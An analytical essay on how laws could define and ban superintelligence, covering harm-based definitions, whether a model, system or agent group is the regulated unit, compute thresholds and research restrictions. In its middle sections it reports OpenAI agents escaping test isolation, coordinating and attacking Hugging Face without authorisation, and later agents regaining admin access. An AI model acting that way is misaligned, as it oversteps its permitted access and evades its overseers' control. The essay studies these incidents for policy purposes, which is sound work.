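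If superintelligence is defined by the harm an AI can do, an AI could stop being a superintelligence without anyone changing it, because its targets improved their security. Suppose an AI could disable the police only by breaking into three separate networks, with a 50% chance of success at each. If the attempts are independent, its chance of disabling the police is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. A year later, the police have improved their security and the chance at each network has fallen to 20%, so the overall chance is 0.8%. If a court took "can" to mean a chance of at least 10%, the AI would no longer be a superintelligence.

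The operator could then reverse the result by running 20 copies. If each copy made its own independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{20} \approx 0.15$$

or 15%. (Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the copies would share the same weaknesses and the police would probably notice the first few.)

If the police let their security deteriorate, an existing AI system could come to meet a definition based on harm. ControlAI's draft makes deliberately operating a superintelligence a crime on each day that it continues, so a company could in principle start committing this crime without changing its software.

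In the real incidents of 2026, how far OpenAI's models got into other online services depended partly on how well other people had protected their credentials. Mondaq reports that the models used "publicly exposed credentials" to get in.

The harm an AI could do also depends on what it can access. Suppose a laboratory keeps a brilliant AI on a computer with no network connection. The AI can't harm the army from there, so the laboratory would argue that it isn't a superintelligence. But an employee could connect it to the internet in a few minutes, and isolation can also fail by accident. In 2026, Anthropic's models compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left supposedly closed test environments connected to the internet.

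ControlAI seems to have anticipated part of this. Under its proposal, a court considering whether a developer was reckless must give no credit for precautions, such as strong containment, that are meant to manage a finished superintelligence rather than prevent one. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't require the court to consider what the system could do without containment, so a defence lawyer could still argue that a contained system was not a superintelligence.

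A much less capable system could qualify if somebody gave it weapons. Suppose the British army let a mediocre AI control thousands of armed drones, and a fault could send them to attack police stations. The drones might count among the AI's "capabilities", and the army couldn't claim an exemption, because the bill's prohibitions bind the Crown. The draft international agreement deals with this case better. It requires that the AI be able to destroy humanity because of its superhuman cognitive performance, so a crude program with a large arsenal wouldn't qualify.

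*Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from Common Dreams, also quotes the sponsors' looser description of the American bill. The harm-based half of that description doesn't require a system to be able to plan the destruction it causes, although the bill itself reportedly does. A simple program that controlled the launch of nuclear missiles might therefore meet the description but probably not the bill's requirement.

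ControlAI handles human help better than the other conditions, but only in its rules on precursor skills such as hacking. Under those rules, a system has a skill "independently" even if people give it money or access, or carry out its instructions, as long as they don't meaningfully direct what it does. A model that paid a stranger to plug in a stolen laptop would still count as having carried out the break-in independently. ControlAI should apply the same rule to its definition of superintelligence. The definition would then also cover the AI in the locked room if all it needed was somebody to connect it.

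### Air guns and nuclear reactors

Other laws define dangerous things by what they could do. British law long defined a firearm as a "lethal barrelled weapon" without saying how dangerous a weapon had to be to count as lethal. Courts decided that even an air gun could be lethal if it could cause a fatal injury when misused, for example when fired at very close range. They assumed a careless or malicious user and an unprotected victim, so police body armour didn't affect whether a gun counted as a firearm. In 2017 Parliament set a threshold, and a weapon now counts as lethal if it can fire a missile with more than one joule of energy at the muzzle.

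Nuclear regulators can't test a reactor's safety by causing a meltdown. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death in an accident. Regulators also use a more practical benchmark, which is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

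Engineers estimate that frequency by listing the events that could start an accident and working out which equipment would then have to fail. If a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and all its backup generators fail in one outage out of 1,000, that sequence should happen about once every 20,000 years. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of.

This works fairly well because pumps and generators have long records of failure, and because inspectors can examine the design before the plant starts operating. The safety goals also don't have to serve as criminal offences, because officials use them to write and judge detailed requirements. An operator can then be penalised for neglecting a generator, which is easy to prove. The estimates may be too optimistic, though. By 2011 five power reactors had melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima,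 in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, although the figure combines very different designs and countries.

An AI regulator could copy the gun courts by fixing the conditions in advance. Finding an equivalent of the joule would be much harder, because nobody knows of a single measurement that tracks the ability to overthrow a government. The nuclear method would be harder still to copy, because no one has failure rates for human resistance to a superintelligence, and a superintelligence, unlike a generator, might look for ways around the safety system.

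### Where the harm-based wording belongs

A legislature should use harm-based wording to state the purpose of the ban, not as the test for criminal liability. A regulator could use that purpose to decide which abilities to list as dangerous, and a judge could use it to decide unclear cases. If the list included "planning", for example, a judge could read it to exclude a delivery company's route planner because that software could not defeat the police.

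A definition based on potential harm can also include a presumption that makes it easier to apply. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, by the large-scale harm that very capable models might foreseeably do to public health, safety or society. Hernandez calls this definition workable, despite her objection to defining by outcomes. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

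ControlAI's draft also says that if a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, a court must presume there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence or helping to develop one. The draft doesn't specify whether the developer may disprove this. It should allow developers to do so, because a security company could make a tool slightly better at finding software flaws without bringing it anywhere near the power to defeat the state. The harm-based definition would then determine what the company had to disprove.

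A test based on harm also suits emergency powers. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity if a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed "a material risk to the security of the United Kingdom", even if the developer had broken no rule. The order would last at most six months unless the Home Secretary renewed it. A mistaken order could cost a company a great deal, but the company could restart its work afterwards.

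If legislators still want harm to be the test, they should write the missing conditions into it. An examiner could assume that the system has ordinary internet access, a stated amount of money and computing power, and people willing to follow its instructions, and that the authorities have the defences they had on a fixed date. The law would also have to state how likely the system must be to succeed in causing the harm. The examiner's answer would still be a forecast, which might be good enough to refuse someone a licence but not to imprison them for life.

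## Is the banned thing a model, a system or a group of agents?

An examiner checking whether an AI meets a legal definition has to decide what to test. She could test a trained model with very little software around it, the same model with all its usual tools, or thousands of copies working together. The British bill and the sponsors' summary of the American one both refer to AI "systems", but neither specifies what counts as part of a system.

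### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of video games without instructions. It used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task by showing it the situation and passing on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how they differ:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model must decide which notes to carry forward.
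- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
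| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a law banned any model that scored above 90%, Astra would be illegal with the second harness and legal with the first, whatever the reasoning effort. If the limit were 50%, its legal status on the Standard harness would depend on a setting the examiner chose.

Such results are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%. A prosecutor who made the same mistake would greatly exaggerate how much the newer model had improved.

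A law that regulated "models" instead of systems would still have to specify the software used to test them, because nobody can test a model without adding some. A standard set of software, or harness, is fairer for comparing companies, but the relevant measure for a ban is what a model can do when used by someone who wants the most from it. The developer's own harness gives a better estimate of that, though a developer who could face prison would have a reason to stop improving it.

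Outsiders may also get better results from a model than its developer does. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the team's open-source harness got 99.95% from Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.16%. This is the team's own claim, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. Still, an examiner should use the strongest harness she can find or build within a fixed budget, and publish it so that developers can run the same test.

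Even then, she wouldn't know in advance exactly what system she was testing. Astra built its own maze solver and small software libraries for particular games when a third harness let it write and run code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

### Europe's "system" is California's "model"

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is one component of a system, which also needs others, such as a user interface. The Act puts some duties on the company that provides a general-purpose model and different duties on those who provide or use a system built from it, such as software for hiring staff.

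California's law on advanced AI defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system", according to the text on CounselStack, and the rest of the definition closely resembles the EU's definition of an AI *system*. A company could therefore argue that its harness is part of the model in California but not in Europe. An international ban would need one vocabulary, and the European one is better because it lets a law assign responsibility both to the company that trained the model and to the company that added the tools.

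The distinction also affects whether a company's safeguards count. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes preliminary experiments in which its production harness and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to break into computers outside their task. An official licensing a product should consider this, but a court applying a ban should not, because someone who stole the model could run it without the harness.

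### Seven hundred agents

Descriptions of what carried out that attack changed over time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, first blamed an autonomous "AI-agent system". On 21 July, Axios blamed a single model in the headline of *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although OpenAI had already attributed the incident to a combination of its models. By August, OpenAI was calling it the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation.

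*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest count. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take a hacking test. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

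A court could therefore count two models, 700 systems or one group. The agents behaved somewhat like an organisation. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in the test so the others could learn from the result.

It's hard to say which agents belonged to the group. A large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July. A week later, agents running on another internal model found material the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own software. These later agents might be new members of the old group or a separate group that found its tools.

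Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They can't be sure how hard the milestones were without more experiments, and they say some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. The incident is good evidence that a group can do more than its members can alone, but it doesn't show that this group was close to superintelligence.

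### Can the copies add up to a superintelligence?

Suppose that a developer runs 50,000 copies of a model, none of which is better than a good human specialist. Together they might still form what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. The drafts treat them differently:

- In the summary by Sanders and Casar, the comparative half of the American definition refers to "an artificial intelligence system", so a court would first have to accept that the copies form one system. The harm-based half refers to "AI systems" in the plural, which fits a group more easily.
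- The British bill's broad definition of an AI system could include a group, and it wouldn't matter that no copy was superhuman, as long as the group could defeat the police or the army.
- Under the draft international agreement, an inspector would have to decide whether "cognitive performance" includes what the copies achieve together. She probably would include it, since the agreement's purpose is to prevent human extinction.
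- S. 2938 requires a system to meet three conditions. One copy might work for long periods while another rewrote the group's software, so the group could meet all the conditions even if no single copy did.

Drafters can't settle whether a ban covers a group of systems just by choosing the singular or the plural. In statutes, the singular normally includes the plural, so a ban on "a system" covers five systems that each meet the definition. But that rule doesn't clearly allow a court to assess five systems together when none of them meets the definition alone.

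Counting agents together causes a problem for a definition that compares AI with humans. If a job takes 700 hours and divides neatly into 700 parts, 700 copies working at human speed can finish it in an hour, while one person needs more than 17 weeks of 40 hours. But 700 people could also finish it in an hour. Under a law that compared a group of agents with an individual, a large number of mediocre agents could therefore count as a superintelligence. An examiner who tests a group should compare it with the best human team.

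A harm-based definition doesn't need that correction, because an army's defeat is just as harmful if 50,000 mediocre agents cause it. But whether a developer has a superintelligence then depends on how many copies it can run, as in the example of the police networks. Two companies might own the same model, and only the one with the larger data centre would have a superintelligence. This makes some sense, because that company could do more damage. A regulator could make the rule predictable by testing groups of increasing size and setting a maximum. If 5,000 cooperating copies came close to the prohibited ability and 500 did not, a licence could allow 500.

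### What counts as an easy modification?

The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", from the first summary of the American bill, would stop a developer from leaving out one component and claiming that its system was harmless. But the summary doesn't define "easily".

Some changes are easy to make. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by switching on two settings, without retraining the model. The settings fixed two problems with the official harness. It had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it had been dropping the oldest messages when the record grew too long.

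Further training, or fine-tuning, takes more effort but can still be cheap. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with one trillion parameters on another 10 billion words or fragments takes about

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is one two-thousandth of the $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in the earlier example of a full training run. By contrast, the European Commission's guidance under the AI Act generally treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the same model, that would be $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is too much for the modification to count as easy.

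A law could define "easily" by giving the examiner a fixed allowance. The figures here are only illustrations:

- $1 million in total costs
- 30 days
- five engineers who know the published methods but none of the developer's secrets
- $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training
- any software tools available to the public on the day of the test

If the engineers can produce the prohibited ability within all of these limits, the original system counts as having it. OpenAI's two settings would fall well within the limits. Turning AlphaGo into a system that can run a company would exceed them, because the engineers would effectively have to train a new model. The allowance should be a fixed amount rather than a share of the original compute, because a stranger with $1 million has the same budget however much the developer spent.

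A better harness published a month after a model's release could make a hard-to-produce ability easy to produce. Convicting the developer for failing to foresee this would be unfair. The court should apply the allowance using the tools that existed when the developer acted, and the regulator should be able to restrict the model once the new tool appears. The clause should also say "modified or combined", because starting a second copy of a model doesn't modify the first.

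### Who would be liable?

A drug company with 500 scientists and a good AI system might outperform any living person in most fields, but that shouldn't make the company a superintelligence. ControlAI's rules on precursor skills already include a suitable test, which is whether people meaningfully direct the important steps. If the scientists choose the projects and reject bad plans, the ability belongs partly to them. If they only approve whatever the AI proposes, the AI system has the ability by itself, and the company should be liable for operating it. Under the British bill, an individual "wholly or partly responsible" for the company's offence would also count as having committed it.

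A user might instead connect one company's model for planning, another's for programming and a third's for persuasion. The user has then built and operated the system, and should be the main defendant. Each supplier sees only its own part of the work. Under the British bill, a supplier would be guilty of facilitating development only if it meant to do so or recklessly disregarded the risk. Individuals would have a defence if they didn't intend to take part and couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so. That seems fair, if a supplier must cut the user off once it learns what the user is doing.

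*How to Count AIs*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law and AI, points out that a "single" agent often already consists of several running copies of different models. It distinguishes two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification ties every action by an AI to a human or company behind it. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into separate, lasting units with stable goals. To achieve both, the article proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and that can hold property and be sued.

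A ban mainly needs thin identification, because the defendants are people and companies. This was fairly simple in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI had launched all the agents. Thick identification would have been harder, because it would have required saying where the group began and ended. Algorithmic corporations might help with ordinary accidents and contracts, but someone secretly building a superintelligence would have no reason to register one.

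Open weights are the hardest case because anyone can download and change a model once its developer publishes the weights. A British court could order the forfeiture of every copy, but it couldn't retrieve files from strangers in other countries. The fixed allowance is a reasonable way to divide liability. If strangers could produce the prohibited ability within the allowance, the developer should be liable for publishing the weights, along with whoever made the change. If the change took far more money or compute than the allowance, only the person who made it should be liable. The allowance should be longer for open weights, perhaps a year instead of 30 days, because strangers can keep trying and the developer can't withdraw the file.

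### Any combination under common control

A legislature could write separate rules for models, systems and groups of agents, or one rule for any combination of them that the same person or company controls.

| What the rule covers | How it would treat the Hugging Face agents | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model | As two models, each tested alone | Abilities that come from tools or numbers |
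| A system | Perhaps as 700 systems, each judged separately | A group whose members all fall short |
| A group of agents | As one group with disputed membership | A single very capable system |
| Any combination under common control | As part of everything that OpenAI was running | Agents with different owners, and AI that nobody controls |

The last rule is the best basis for a ban. A developer couldn't escape it by moving an ability from the model into the harness, or by dividing one powerful system into many weak ones. Company law already uses a similar idea. California's AI statute, for example, treats companies "under common control" as affiliates, so a developer couldn't escape by putting each component in a different subsidiary either.

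"Control" needs a careful definition, though. OpenAI would say it didn't control the 700 agents in July, since it had tried to keep them apart and no employee told them to attack anybody. The law should therefore define control as having the authority and the practical means to start and stop the agents, both of which OpenAI clearly had. It should exempt companies that only rent out computers, because otherwise every customer of a large cloud provider would become part of one enormous combination.

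The rule would also fail in the case that most worries supporters of a ban, an AI that has escaped everyone's control. To cover that case, the law should hold responsible whoever last had the power to stop the AI.

Agents with different owners might also start cooperating without anyone arranging it. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents using improvised message boards. If agents from three companies met on such a board and became dangerous together, no company would control the whole group. Each company could still stop its own agents, so the law should require it to do so as soon as it learns of the group, and punish any company that refuses.

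## Does the ban cover research, training runs and weaker systems?

A law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late, so all three drafts that would ban superintelligence also restrict earlier steps. These include large training runs, some weaker systems and, most controversially, research.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under which governments would promise not to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI". The ban applies even before anyone builds a superintelligence because, they argue, nobody knows where the point of no return is. They contrast this with an international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer such lasers but doesn't stop anyone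 from making one by accident. An army could lock away a laser it made by accident, but Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could do that with a superintelligence.

They would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. They also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, inspectors would have to police how people run it as well as what they train, which would be more intrusive.

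### The limits in the draft agreement

The agreement sets three levels of training compute:

| Activity | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Either kind of training | From $10^{22}$ FLOP up to the relevant limit | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Either kind of training | Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Unrestricted |

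The highest limit is slightly below the compute developers used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues expected models below the limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted some margin in case methods improved.

The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can still stop anyone from greatly improving these models, even though they can't stop people from using the published weights. The earlier example of further training, which took $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, would be legal with approval.

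To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give officials access to its data, and estimate the compute needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

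Inspectors can't count a secret run's operations, so the agreement also controls chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues justify the number by how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit:

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times r \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the compute needed, $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of operations each chip can do per second, and $u$ is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice. On a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, with $r$ about $2 \times 10^{15}$ and $u$ one half, a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level that requires approval, takes about a week. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the prohibited level, takes two years.

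Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Finding existing chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 chips is well below that.

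### What each draft means by a precursor

The American bill sets the threshold for its pause at $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the agreement's limit for new models. A company could train a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, during the American pause but not under the agreement.

The American bill is stricter in another respect. The Standard reports that it would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, whereas the agreement allows some further training. Read literally, the bill would stop a company from retraining a chatbot that had started helping people hack hospitals, at least until the new department was running. The sponsors can't want that, so the bill needs an exception for safety repairs if it doesn't already have one.

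Compute is only one of the precursors that the drafts restrict. The agreement has a broad category of dangerous activities, the American bill lists abilities, and ControlAI's British draft has three separate definitions:

| Draft | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Dangerous AI activities | Those that "substantially increase the risk of an artificial superintelligence being created" |
| American bill | "Superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Abilities such as deceiving people or helping to design weapons |
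| British draft | Precursor resource | "An essential input to a process that materially contributes" to developing superintelligence |
| British draft | Precursor skill | An ability whose growth is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system" |
| British draft | Precursor accelerant | A goal that would make superintelligence "significantly more likely or significantly more feasible" |

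These phrases would be far too vague for a criminal court by themselves. To apply "indicative of proximity", a judge would have to recognise the signs of something nobody has seen. But under the British draft, a resource, skill or accelerant counts only if regulations also specify it, so a developer could look it up.

Compute must be on the list of resources. Designated suppliers would have to record who gets it, how much and, as far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. The draft measures compute as capacity, not as the total used in a training run. A company that ran a small cluster for two years could therefore attract less attention than one that ran a large cluster for a day, even if the first company did more training.

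The draft's list of skills must include hacking, manipulating people, obtaining money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against improving these skills, including filtering the training data. The precautions must also cover harmless abilities that improve a listed skill. For example, a model that writes better software will usually be better at breaking into it, so a company selling only a coding assistant might have to hold back its main product. The draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish programming ability from early hacking ability.

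### What compute misses

A limit on training compute treats a model that drives cars the same as a model that can do AI research if both took the same number of operations to train. The agreement therefore lets officials exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses. Dangerous improvements that don't count toward a compute limit are harder to address.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. For a model with $N$ parameters, producing each word takes about $2N$ operations and learning from it takes about $6N$. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a problem, all of the same length, and learns from the best four. Producing the attempts then takes $128N$ operations for every $24N$ spent on learning, so a developer who reported only the learning would leave out 84% of the compute. The agreement counts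 reinforcement learning as training, but it doesn't specify whether the discarded attempts count, and it should include them.

The agreement sets no limit on inference, which means running a finished model. A trillion-parameter model could write 500 billion words of reasoning with $10^{24}$ FLOP, the most the agreement allows for training a new model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developers increasingly use inference to improve results. They didn't limit it because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI, and because in August 2025 models didn't obviously seem capable enough to make much progress towards superintelligence by inference alone. That judgement is out of date if the American sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate is right that models can automate AI research.

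In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 80 billion words generated by a stronger model would take $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, just too little to need approval. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The student would be weaker than its teacher, but usually more capable than if it had been trained on the same amount of ordinary text. A law could reduce this problem by requiring approval whenever a developer trains a general-purpose model mainly on the output of a model above the limit.

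Developers can also spread training across many places. If 100 clusters of 16 chips could work together without any delay, they would finish a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a week instead of the two years one cluster would need. The agreement prohibits this because it treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find 100 small rooms instead of one large building. In practice, delays between clusters would slow the work, which is why the agreement restricts research into better methods of distributed training.

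Better algorithms are the hardest problem for a compute limit, because they let a developer do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Ordinary progress would take about two years to achieve the same reduction. Researchers might also find a method unlike today's neural networks that needs so much less compute that the limits would hardly matter.

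In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues think a cap can't be enough, because capabilities come from both compute and algorithms, and developers could still advance through one if only the other were limited. Miotti's group has also moved away from a cap; its British draft only monitors compute.

### Banning research

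The agreement restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the compute it needs
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or get round the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each restricted project as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled projects, and would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

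Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They reply to critics that the restrictions would be narrow and have little effect outside AI. Under their proposal, work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities. They also point out that scientists have accepted such limits before. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments combining DNA from different organisms.

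The exemption for applications would be harder to apply than it looks. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official reading their paper then could reasonably have classified it as translation software and exempted it, allowing perhaps the most important advance of the decade. An official strict enough to avoid that mistake would also have to block a lot of ordinary work. Theory is even harder to classify, because a proof about how quickly networks can learn might lead to a better training method in ten years or never.

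Restricting publication raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anybody thought of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question remains open.

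They also mention that the United States used its arms-export rules to restrict encryption software until 1996. That precedent is weaker than it sounds. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan back into a computer. A year later a federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment.

Academics might object even more to the monitoring. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them do work that officials might want to ask about.

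They acknowledge the charge that all this would help authoritarian governments, but reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might hold power that nobody could challenge. This will persuade people who think superintelligence is near, but somebody who thinks it is 50 years away would see only the surveillance.

A government could avoid much of the conflict over free speech by controlling experiments instead of papers. Researchers usually need to test a new training method on a fairly large model before anybody relies on it, and the agreement's whitelist would already stop them from doing so above $10^{22}$ FLOP without permission. A law could keep that rule and leave publishing unrestricted. People running a secret project could then read the papers too, which is a serious drawback, but courts are much more likely to accept a limit on using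 a data centre than a ban on teaching.

### Safety research and automated research

Researchers who want to make AI safe often need powerful models to study, and some companies hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AI systems to do this work might be untrustworthy or might not solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Existing models would remain available, and officials could approve larger training runs for safety evaluations.

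ControlAI's draft is stricter. Suppose a university trains a model to hack in order to learn how to defend hospitals against such models. If the training were designed to materially improve that precursor skill, the researchers could face life in prison. They couldn't defend themselves by showing that they meant well or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". ControlAI presumably excluded these defences because any company could describe its work as safety research. Licensing such projects in secure facilities would be better, since a company that lied to get a licence would leave evidence.

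The draft mentions freedom of expression only once, in its definition of human manipulation, where it protects what the manipulated people say or do. It does not similarly protect researchers who publish.

Both bills are particularly strict about AI that does AI research. Casar wants to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" and, according to Common Dreams, told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement". The British draft classifies automated AI research as an accelerant and sets the same penalties for pursuing it as for developing superintelligence.

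ControlAI's wording is useful because it distinguishes assistance from autonomy. It covers research only if an AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer who tells a program to try 500 settings overnight and keep the best one is probably not covered, because she chose the method. She probably would be covered if she let an AI decide each night which new idea to test.

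A company could try to get round this by paying somebody to approve every plan without reading it. The draft disregards such token involvement for precursor skills, but not for automated research. It also defines an accelerant as the objective of "enabling" AI to do the research, so a company that bought and used a finished AI researcher might argue that it wasn't enabling anything. ControlAI should fix both points.

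### The step in the cloning law

Britain has banned a feared technology by forbidding a single step. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 didn't cover cloned human embryos, because it defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. Parliament feared that someone might use the gap to produce a cloned baby, and passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks.

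The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". Scientists with a licence could still make cloned embryos in a laboratory for research, and a team in Newcastle got a licence in 2004. Prosecutors didn't have to wait for a birth or prove that the child was a copy of anybody.

This worked because every practical way to produce a cloned baby required placing a cloned embryo in a womb. A doctor can't do that without noticing, it happens after the research and before the birth, and almost nobody has another reason to do it.

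The nearest equivalent in AI is starting a very large training run, a deliberate act that happens in a particular building, uses expensive equipment and leaves records. But companies have many ordinary reasons to start one. And while there was no alternative to the womb, companies can reach dangerous abilities without a very large training run, by improving an existing model or running many more copies of it.

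A ban could also cover letting AI systems run AI research without human approval. This is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and few companies could claim to have done it by accident. But it is much harder for outsiders to detect, since a laboratory can hand over the decisions without buying any chips.

A criminal law should therefore forbid anyone without a licence from training a model above the compute limit or letting AI direct AI research. A regulator can oversee smaller runs, further training and experiments with new methods, and can refuse permission without sending anyone to prison. Only publishing an idea should not be a crime, just as a biologist with a licence could write about cloned embryos in 2001.

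The cloning law also shows the risk of tying a definition to one technique. Parliament had written the 1990 Act around fertilisation because that was how people made embryos. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for another way to build AI. They define AI much more broadly, and admit that their definition may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. In 2008 Parliament replaced the cloning ban with a rule that doctors could place only "permitted" embryos in a woman, so that a new technique would be illegal until Parliament allowed it. The agreement's whitelist of training methods follows the same principle.

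## How far below the line should development stop?

If a law restricts the steps towards superintelligence, somebody has to decide how far short of it developers must stop. This distance, called the buffer margin, is hard to set because developers mostly improve AI in small steps. If AI improved in a few enormous leaps, a government could simply forbid the next one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 points of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A regulator who compared each new model with the previous best would usually find it only slightly better, and would have little basis for saying that it had crossed the line.

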